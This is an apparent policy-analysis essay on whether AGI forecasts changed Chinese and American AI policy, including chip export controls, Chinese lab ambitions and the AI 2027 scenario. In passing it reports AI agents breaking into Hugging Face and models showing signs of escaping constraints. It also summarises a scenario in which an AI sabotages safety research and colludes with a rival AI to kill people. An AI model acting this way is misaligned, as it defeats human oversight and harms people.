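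A government might leave its most sensitive goal out of a public plan, so spending is better evidence. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. That was enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips, the size American companies were building, but Chinese owners had spread the chips across many smaller data centres and left many underused. Transformer reported in 2026 that the state had still made no concerted move to pool computing power. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had cost about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

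The largest Chinese commitments look smaller next to American ones. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for the entire AI industry, including robotics, drones and new materials. Alibaba followed with $52.4 billion over three years for cloud and AI hardware. That was more than it had invested in the previous decade, but only $17.5 billion a year. By 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for that year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. At its announced pace, Alibaba would spend about a ninth of the four companies' average.

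Low spending could mean that Chinese investors don't believe in AGI or that they can't buy enough chips. The Believer argued that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they had the chips, and the Skeptic replied that the companies had chips but hadn't gathered them into clusters. The Believer's explanation looks more plausible than it did in 2025, given how little Huawei can produce compared with Nvidia. But a government that believed AGI was imminent would have even more reason to collect its chips in one place if they were scarce.

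Some Chinese thinkers think the American spending is a mistake. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's AI bubble to burst. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, China is investing more narrowly, in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid such a bubble. An official who shared Di's view would see no reason to match Amazon's spending.

China's drive to make its own chips is weak evidence for or against a race to AGI. The state launched its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, long before Chinese leaders used the term AGI, and the third round of funding, worth $47 billion, would make sense even if China only wanted chips for phones, cars and missiles.

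### What Chinese companies want

The heads of China's leading labs talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, described research on superintelligence and keeping it aligned. ChinaTalk also quotes doubters such as Robin Li of Baidu, who said nobody yet knew how to reach that level.

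In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and would be a starting point for superintelligence, according to aisnackbytes, in *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*. Wu had earlier made a commercial case for AGI, arguing that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of world GDP. An NBC News article, summarised in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), treated Alibaba's new position as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

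Chinese companies now also talk openly about AI that improves AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These remarks matter more than slogans about AGI because Aschenbrenner expects automated research to turn a short lead into a long one. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious exception.

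Chinese companies' models show that their ambition to build AGI is real. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it ranked fourth of 189 models on one independent index. DeepSeek and Zhipu also released strong new models that summer. A company that cared only about applications could have adapted an existing model for far less money.

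Yet all three companies released these models with open weights, which is an odd way to pursue a lasting national advantage. They also have much less money than their rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang Jie asked the government for a better business environment, less pressure on start-ups and fairer competition with big firms, which does not resemble a request for a Manhattan Project.

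In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, but said that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole concentrate on cheaper models, wider use and putting AI into physical machines. That still seems right for the government, but it may understate how far the best laboratories treat efficiency as a way to reach AGI with fewer chips.

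### AGI with a body

Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be embodied, meaning it can act in the physical world. A language model can describe how to carry a full cup of tea across a room, for example, without being able to adjust its grip when the cup starts to tip.

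If Zhu and Yao are right, counting giant data centres is a poor way to measure China's progress. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to VandeHei, and factory robots could produce the experience that embodied AI needs. On Zhu's theory, some of China's spending on robots could therefore be spending on AGI, whereas the Skeptic treats it as a sign that Beijing is interested in something else.

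Robots are weak evidence that China is racing to AGI, because its population has shrunk for four years in a row, which is reason enough to automate factories. A shortage of advanced chips and capital may also have shaped the scientific debate about scaling. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for labs with less of both. If Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they liked, more Chinese scientists might find scaling convincing.

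### Reasons to doubt the Skeptic

A secret project is the hardest possibility to rule out. Xi sometimes invokes "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, though he has not applied the idea to AGI. A project large enough to overtake the American laboratories would need many chips, and China has few to spare. Diverting them would probably have slowed Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, yet all three kept releasing stronger models through the summer of 2026. A smaller project, such as a military team working with a stolen American model, could stay hidden much more easily.

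The Believer's best evidence in 2025 was the attention that leaders gave DeepSeek. Liang met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and in his annual report Li then promised wider use of large models and more AI-enabled phones. AI's political standing has risen further since. Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) saw the speech as part of a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy.

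The Believer also argued that nobody worries about AGI destroying humanity without believing that AGI is possible. In 2025 the Chinese voices expressing this worry were mainly scientists and other public thinkers, but in 2026 official publications began to express it too. *Three Paths for China to Lead Global AI Governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Xi called in the Shanghai speech for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI always under human control. A week later the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control* (Zhong Yan, 2026), about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The article cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely, and blamed America's market-led approach for the break-in. VandeHei's claim that September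 that Beijing doesn't get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI" was therefore already too strong.

The journal itself went further on November 16, when it published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The article said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The wording was deliberate, since Qiushi's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face* (2026).

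It is uncertain how much the *Qiushi* article reveals about policy. Some readers may take it as the journal's opinion, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". The article contains no date for AGI and no call to slow down, but it suggests that people near the top of the Party now take the possibility seriously, which the Skeptic doubted. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent. Nothing in the article directly contradicts them.

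Fear of losing control can also lead to rules rather than a race. Four days after the article came out, Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed letting AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution, according to Guangming Online's *How to Draw Boundaries for AI Agents* (2026). Chinese companies could follow Fang's rule and still automate most of their research, as long as a person approved each new model.

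### Whether American talk has changed Chinese behaviour

If American talk of a race were pushing China into one, as advocates of restraint fear, we would expect Chinese officials to have responded with plans or money for AGI. The table lists some American moves and what happened in China after each. Its sources are Transformer and Meta-Guide for 2025, Asia Times (2026) for the chip controls and the remarks of July 2026, and CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) for the last row.

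| American move | What followed in China |
|---|---|
| From October 2022: bans on selling advanced chips | Companies smuggled chips, trained models in Southeast Asian data centres and turned to distillation |
| July 2025: the AI Action Plan declares a race for "global dominance" | August 2025: the State Council sets targets for AI adoption |
| July 23, 2026: Trump says "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win" | July 26: a Global Times commentary advises China to keep to a path "suited to its own realities" |
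| September 2026: Trump renames AI "super intelligence" | The foreign ministry says it "attaches importance" to the new term |

Chinese responses to American talk about AI are mild. The Global Times commentator, writing for a Party-owned newspaper, thought Washington had given up on defeating China outright and was trying to prolong its advantage. He did not call for a crash programme, and recommended that China continue as it was. A month earlier, Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, had said that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" and lay in its factories and its variety of industries.

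Chinese observers may also see American policy as less concerned with AGI than Americans do. Biden's advisers worried that AGI was imminent, while some of Trump's dismissed the idea. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that Cai Cuihong, a professor at the university, believes the last three administrations all shared the premise that China is America's main strategic competitor in AI. An observer who sees a decade of steady pressure has little reason to react when the forecasts in American speeches change.

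Chip controls have had a clearer effect than talk. They pushed Chinese companies towards second-hand chipmaking machines and the workarounds in the table. Chan and R. David Edelman, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, say that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to commit even more firmly to a self-reliant chip supply. China had already wanted its own chips for years, but the controls gave companies like DeepSeek a practical reason to care about that goal. All of this would help a Chinese AGI project if there were one, and it helps Chinese factories just as much.

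Talk of a race may have harmed cooperation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, was in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about a race made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and any damage did not last, since Xi called for AI to stay under human control a year later.

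Xi also used the speech to say what Beijing wants in return, urging countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI or putting one country's security above another's, an evident reference to American controls. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports that he promoted open-source technology and challenged American influence over the rules. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan blamed repeated unilateral export controls for the loss of trust between major powers, and said this loss had held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Chinese officials have a motive for this complaint, since they want the controls lifted. It is still the most direct evidence of an American effect on Chinese policy, though it concerns China's willingness to cooperate rather than how fast it develops AI.

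### Signs of a real change of course

ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to centralise resources radically while changing their public tone. The tone has begun to change, at least about risk, but there has been no move to centralise resources.

The clearest sign that China is racing to AGI would be the state ordering Huawei to send most of its best chips to one laboratory or site. That would take chips from the hospitals, factories and app developers that the AI+ Initiative is meant to serve, and officials would miss their 2027 adoption targets as a result. A government is unlikely to miss its own targets just for appearances, and Chinese companies short of computing power would have trouble hiding the shortage.

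Changes in wording would be easier to make and so less convincing, but a plan with a date and a budget for AGI would be stronger evidence than a promise to explore paths to it. A third possible sign is DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu ceasing to publish their best models. On its own, that could just as well reflect fear of hackers or a wish to charge customers. If the labs' senior researchers also stopped publishing papers and moved to a state institute, a race would be the likelier explanation.

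## How to tell whether a forecast changed policy

American officials often talk about beating China at AI, but that doesn't show that they expect AGI soon. Hass (2026) played clips in *The Beijing Brief* in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race". Neither mentioned a date. People say similar things about shipbuilding, and someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could say them about AI.

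### Four tests

To show that a forecast changed what a government did, an investigator has to answer four questions.

1. Did the forecast reach the people who made the decision before they made it?
2. Do their private records or later interviews mention it?
3. Does the decision make sense only if they believed the forecast?
4. Would something else have led to the same decision anyway?

The order of events can rule out a forecast as the cause of a policy. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China a month before ChatGPT appeared, so alarm about ChatGPT can't explain the original controls, although earlier worries about AGI might. A forecast that came before a policy still may not have influenced it, because officials ignore most of what they read. They may also have understood the forecast differently from its author. Salvaggio tracked how the meaning of AGI changed during an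 interview that Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, gave to the journalist Ezra Klein. The term first meant a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better. It then narrowed to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems" and, after several more changes, came to mean systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. A president who hears that AGI is three years away could have any of these meanings in mind.

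Private records matter because officials have good reasons to say in public whatever will win support. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." An official who wants a chip factory for the jobs may justify it by talking about the race with China. Interviews with former officials are better evidence than speeches, though the people interviewed like to appear far-sighted. The best evidence would be a memo, written before the decision, whose recommendation depended on when advanced AI was forecast to arrive, but governments usually keep such memos secret for years.

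Whether a decision makes sense without the forecast is a question of probability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a president expects AGI within three years, and the president then approves new power stations for data centres. If a president who expected AGI would do that 90 percent of the time, and one who didn't would do it 80 percent of the time, the observer's estimate should rise only to about 33 percent. Suppose the president instead orders the leading AI companies to merge into one secret project. If a president who expected AGI would do that 20 percent of the time, and one who didn't would do it 1 percent of the time, the estimate should rise from 30 percent to about 90 percent.

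So far the American government has done nothing that drastic. Rendall and colleagues write that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. This inaction is only weak evidence against belief in a near date. With the same invented numbers, the absence of a merger would lower the estimate only from 30 to 26 percent, because most believers in a near date wouldn't order one either.

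Other possible causes include a general fear of China, lobbying, trade bargaining and what existing AI systems can do. Vice President JD Vance expressed that fear of China when he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that the United States was probably 12 months to two years ahead in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He said America might never regain its edge if China caught up, The Blaze reported. This is close to the racers' claim about a lasting advantage, but it depends on the size of the lead and doesn't require AGI.

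Sometimes a forecast and another cause would each have been enough to produce a policy. The forecast can still affect the timing, which matters a good deal in a race. For example, a government that already fears China might tighten its chip rules two years sooner because of a forecast, even if it would have tightened them eventually. Forecasts and policies can also change at the same time without either causing the other. An impressive new model may lead forecasters to bring their dates forward and officials to write new rules in the same month.

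These tests probably miss some influence. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do. An adviser who believes AGI is three years away might never draft a treaty that would take ten years to negotiate, leaving no decision for researchers to study and perhaps no memo.

### Words, organisation, and money or law

The kind of change a forecast brings about also matters. Changing a speech takes almost no effort. Creating an office takes staff and a budget, though a later president can close it. Large appropriations and new laws are the strongest evidence, because other programmes compete for the money and opponents can block the vote. Executive orders are easier to undo than statutes, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office.

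In the European Union, the Commission president's forecast changed much more than policy did. In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as a sign of how seriously European leaders now take AGI. But it also found that Europe hosted only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI strategies did not match the pace of the competition. The paper's main recommendation was that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare.

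Washington had a similar organisational gap. In September 2025 about 80 people, including the Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the Capitol to discuss AGI. Their estimates of when it would arrive varied widely, and some warned against basing policy on any single date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the meeting and notes that the government still lacked robust plans for future systems that create risks across society. One of its proposals was a coordinating office for advanced AI, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event, so the attendees were probably more worried about AI than most of Congress.

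Counting how often members of Congress say "AGI" would not show whether policy changed, and it would mix people who expect AGI with people who mock the idea and people quoting a witness. Mentions of China are just as ambiguous. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of themes in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, describes an "AI nationalism" in which American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. It quotes one speaker who warned against adopting regulations like China's, which someone could argue without any forecast of AGI.

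### AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 3, 2025) is a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI makes software progress at the leading American company 50% faster in early 2026 and comes close to automating programming a year later. China, which is well behind, steals the company's model. AI systems then improve their successors so quickly that superintelligence arrives by December 2027. When the company notices signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives has to choose between slowing down and keeping the company's lead of a few months over China.

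*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing, and the American and Chinese systems secretly cooperate and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down enough to switch to a safer design, which works. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, told Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they had tried for some time to write a happier ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but couldn't find one in which the geopolitics seemed realistic.

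The title of AI 2027 made many readers think its writers were more certain than they were. Most of the writers thought 2027 was close to the most likely year for AI to automate all human work, but that it could also happen much later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date he thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after, was 2028. He and his colleagues updated their forecasts around January 2026, and his median moved to 2030, though he still gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

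The press exaggerated this revision. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to program by itself in the early 2030s rather than 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said there were substantial errors in such coverage, including a Guardian article with almost the same headline. Lifland told Filan that journalists had taken his own, later dates from the front page of the group's forecasting model and attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his date for automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An official who saw only the January headlines could have concluded that the danger had receded, so an investigator trying to find out what officials believed would need to know which version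 they had read.

The scenario reached the White House. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on May 15 in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later he released an interview with the vice president, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

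The committee faces that choice in the story, but Vance could easily have got the idea elsewhere. American politicians had been talking about an AI race with China since 2017, and before *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. It is more surprising that he didn't dismiss a pause outright, since in February 2025, before the scenario appeared, Fortune (2025) had described him as a vocal critic of European tech rules.

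Nothing Vance or the administration did in the following months looks like a response to the forecast. The July 2025 Action Plan pursued exports and deregulation, which the administration already wanted. In August, Vance doubted that AI would cause mass unemployment and called such worries a distraction from trade and immigration, according to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025). His remarks don't sound like those of someone who expected AI to automate all human work within a few years, though a person can expect AGI soon and still think most workers will keep their jobs.

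Vance's position changed visibly in April 2026, after a White House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found flaws in some of the world's most carefully secured software. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that he grew concerned and joined a call with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that by June, Trump had signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity.

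The timing favours Mythos as the cause. Vance had known about the forecast for almost a year without visibly changing his position, and he acted soon after officials briefed him on what an existing model could do. *AI 2027* may have helped him grasp the briefing more quickly. Comparing him with officials who received the same briefing but had never read the scenario could test this. The public evidence shows that the forecast reached a senior official and affected what he was willing to discuss, but without that comparison or a private record, it doesn't show that the forecast changed a policy.

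Lifland said the response to *AI 2027* was larger than he had expected, roughly in the top tenth of outcomes he had thought possible, but he was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) followed with a story about what governments should do, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its influence may be easier to trace, because a government that adopted one of its unusual proposals would leave clearer evidence of where the idea came from. *AI 2027* was explicitly not a recommendation, so it gave officials no advice to follow.

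### How companies used the race

"When the chips are down", a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to get the policies they want. Liu summarized the paper in Transformer, which Hashim edits and which shares its main funder with some of the groups it discusses. The summary compares what companies said in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings with what the government did.

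Much of this material concerns military contracts and regulation. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI, and the Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That year, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race.

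Companies had an obvious interest in the arms-race argument. The AI Now Institute separately calls it a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them support from their own government and possibly from others. But that interest doesn't show that the argument changed anyone's vote. Defence Secretary Mark Esper was already asking technology companies to work with the military in 2019, so the Pentagon might have raised its AI budget without much lobbying. Liu also doesn't compare these campaigns with similar ones that never mentioned China, which would help to show how much difference mentioning China made.

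Both the Biden and Trump administrations described AI as a race with China, but US policy moved from denying China chips towards selling them. The race story alone therefore can't explain either policy. Liu offers two explanations for the difference. Biden's advisers worried more about imminent AGI than Trump's did, and the two administrations listened to different companies, with Anthropic's views closer to Biden's policy and Nvidia's closer to Trump's. Both factors changed with the election, so we can't tell from this history which mattered more. A better test would be an official who changed either employers or views on AGI, but not both.

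### Officials in an imagined crisis

In another approach, RAND gave people a forecast and watched what they recommended. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised an imaginary president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

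The participants recognised that they had to judge whether China's timetable was technically plausible and whether the company had built what it said it had, but they had no quick way to check either claim. They wanted the government to be able to find out for itself, and to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Despite their uncertainty, they often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

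Participants' advice varied with how large they thought the advantage of reaching AGI first would be. Those who thought it was large wanted a more aggressive response that would require skipping the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

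This supports the idea that a date can affect advice, but the exercise wasn't designed to measure how much. Every run used the same 12-month deadline, so there is no comparison group that heard a later date. The participants' politics may also have shaped their beliefs. Someone who already wanted to confront China might be more willing to believe that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. The participants were also advising an imaginary president, so they didn't have to find the money or answer to Congress.

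Opinion polls also can't show whether a forecast changed policy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that dozens of current and former officials put the risk of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. This is useful evidence that people in government worry about AI, but it can't show whether a forecast caused the worry or whether it would change what these officials recommended.

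A survey experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers would randomly split a group of officials in half, give one half a briefing that predicts AGI by 2029 and the other an otherwise identical briefing that predicts it by 2045, then ask both whether they would support stricter chip controls. If 60 percent of the first half and 50 percent of the second said yes, the estimated effect of the earlier date would be 10 points. But with only 30 officials in each half, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Researchers would need nearly 400 in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that size. Recruiting that many members of the public would be much easier, but they don't write export rules and may react differently from officials who have spent years working on China.

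RAND's format would be an easier place to start. Researchers could tell some groups that China aimed to reach AGI in 12 months and others that it aimed to do so in ten years, keeping everything else the same. They could then at least see whether the groups given the shorter timeline were more willing to skip the government's normal procedures.

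## Chip export controls

Chip controls are the best available test of whether a forecast changed American policy. Some of the officials who drafted the first rules in 2022 took AGI seriously, and several have since explained their reasoning. In 2025 a new administration, whose AI adviser dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, began to let China buy some of the restricted chips.

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a common training chip in 2022, scores about 5,000. The later H100 and H200 score nearly 16,000.

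| Date | What the government did | Limit or quantity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Chips scoring 4,800 or more that also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Closed gaps in the first rule | Nvidia's A800 and H800, and Chinese companies' facilities abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Tools made anywhere, except in Japan and the Netherlands |
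| January 2025 | Issued a worldwide licensing rule but never enforced it | About 50,000 H100s for most countries through 2027 |
| August 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China | 15 percent of the revenue for the government |
| January 2026 | Opened the way to H200 sales | At most half the number shipped to American customers |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips in overseas data centres | A total score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s |

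### The official reasons

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published the first rule on October 7, 2022. It required companies to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, which the bureau would normally refuse. The rule also covered chips made with American technology in Taiwan or elsewhere. Trump's first administration had used the same power against Huawei.

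The US justified its 2022 chip export controls with concerns that a government could have without expecting AGI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the chips as "used in military applications". The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, cited China's human rights abuses and its military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction. It also cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

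Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had given a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States should no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as chips, and should keep "as large of a lead as possible". He applied this thinking not only to computing but also to biotechnology and clean energy, where nobody expects a single decisive breakthrough like AGI.

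### What the officials believed

The plan came largely from two groups outside government, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 report gave no date for AGI. The other was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, then led by Jason Matheny. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, including advanced AI. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports for CSET that called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment.

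By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls and got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to agree on them. So some of the people drafting the policy already held ideas about where AI was heading and didn't have to get them from others.

Buchanan gave the fullest account of those ideas in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. He said his conviction came from "scaling laws", the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic described this relationship mathematically, and OpenAI's GPT-3 provided more evidence a few months later. If computing power determined how good AI became, then chips were the thing to control. This reasoning relies on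 a forecast of a trend, without a date.

In his 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan came closer to giving a date, saying the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. He called chip controls "a robustly good thing that we could do early to buy the space". But he told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", because the same chips help with nuclear weapons design and codebreaking.

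The two statements are compatible. An official who expects AGI but might be wrong has good reason to choose a policy that would be useful even without it. The policy is therefore poor evidence of an official's beliefs, since someone who had never thought about AGI could have signed the same rule. Buchanan also has reason to stress the other justifications now, because they make the controls easier to defend to people who find AGI far-fetched.

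The closest thing to a private record is an Axios column published two days before Biden left office. It reported that, whatever officials said in public, every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, and that the team had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The column gave this as the reason for the chip controls. Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine who prevailed.

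But those conversations describe a race in AI generally, and officials looking back from January 2025 knew about ChatGPT and what followed. The column also predicted that no single country would win, since rivals would soon match any large advance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that fear of China getting to AGI first fed into the 2022 controls. That fits what is known about some of the drafters but doesn't show that Biden or Sullivan approved the controls for that reason.

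Other pressures help explain the timing. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China held military exercises, firing missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises "clarified" the need to act quickly but were not the reason for the controls. That month the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

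Without Buchanan's group, Washington would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment. Trump's first administration had already blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of its best machines. This history does less to explain the ban on AI chips, which Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called one of the biggest surprises. Buchanan recalled that the world was focused on COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine at the time. Without his group, officials might have waited until ChatGPT made AI a political issue, by which time Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of H100s. The belief that computing power would matter a great deal to AI's future therefore probably brought the ban forward by months or years. An official could hold that belief without expecting AGI by any particular year.

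Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, rejects the military explanation. He called it "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", arguing that China's army would get the chips it needed regardless of the rules. He thinks the controls are about economic competition. He has a point about scale, since an army can run many useful systems on a few thousand smuggled chips, while a ban on all commercial sales mainly hurts companies such as Alibaba. But someone worried about AGI, and not only about market share, could also want to hold back a rival's whole AI industry.

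### The last Biden rules

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside it. In October 2023 the government banned those too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip close to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies overruled her. Buchanan says that in hindsight he would have started with the 2023 measure, which is based on a chip's computing power relative to its area.

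The rule with the clearest sign of concern about AI itself was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the administration's last week. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Restricted chips can also run simulations for missile design, but model weights are useful only for running AI. Officials could still have wanted to protect the weights from hackers and spies without expecting the models to become AGI.

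The chip limits were meant to keep American chips from reaching China through other countries. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, said both parties agreed at the end of 2024 that this diversion was the biggest risk. Exporting more chips to the Gulf or Southeast Asia made it more likely that some would reach China, but tighter limits might lead customers there to buy from Huawei instead.

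Companies didn't have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That left the next administration to decide whether to enforce the rule, and in May it announced that it would not. David Sacks had argued that America had to repeal the rule to win the AI race.

### What the H20 and H200 sales reveal

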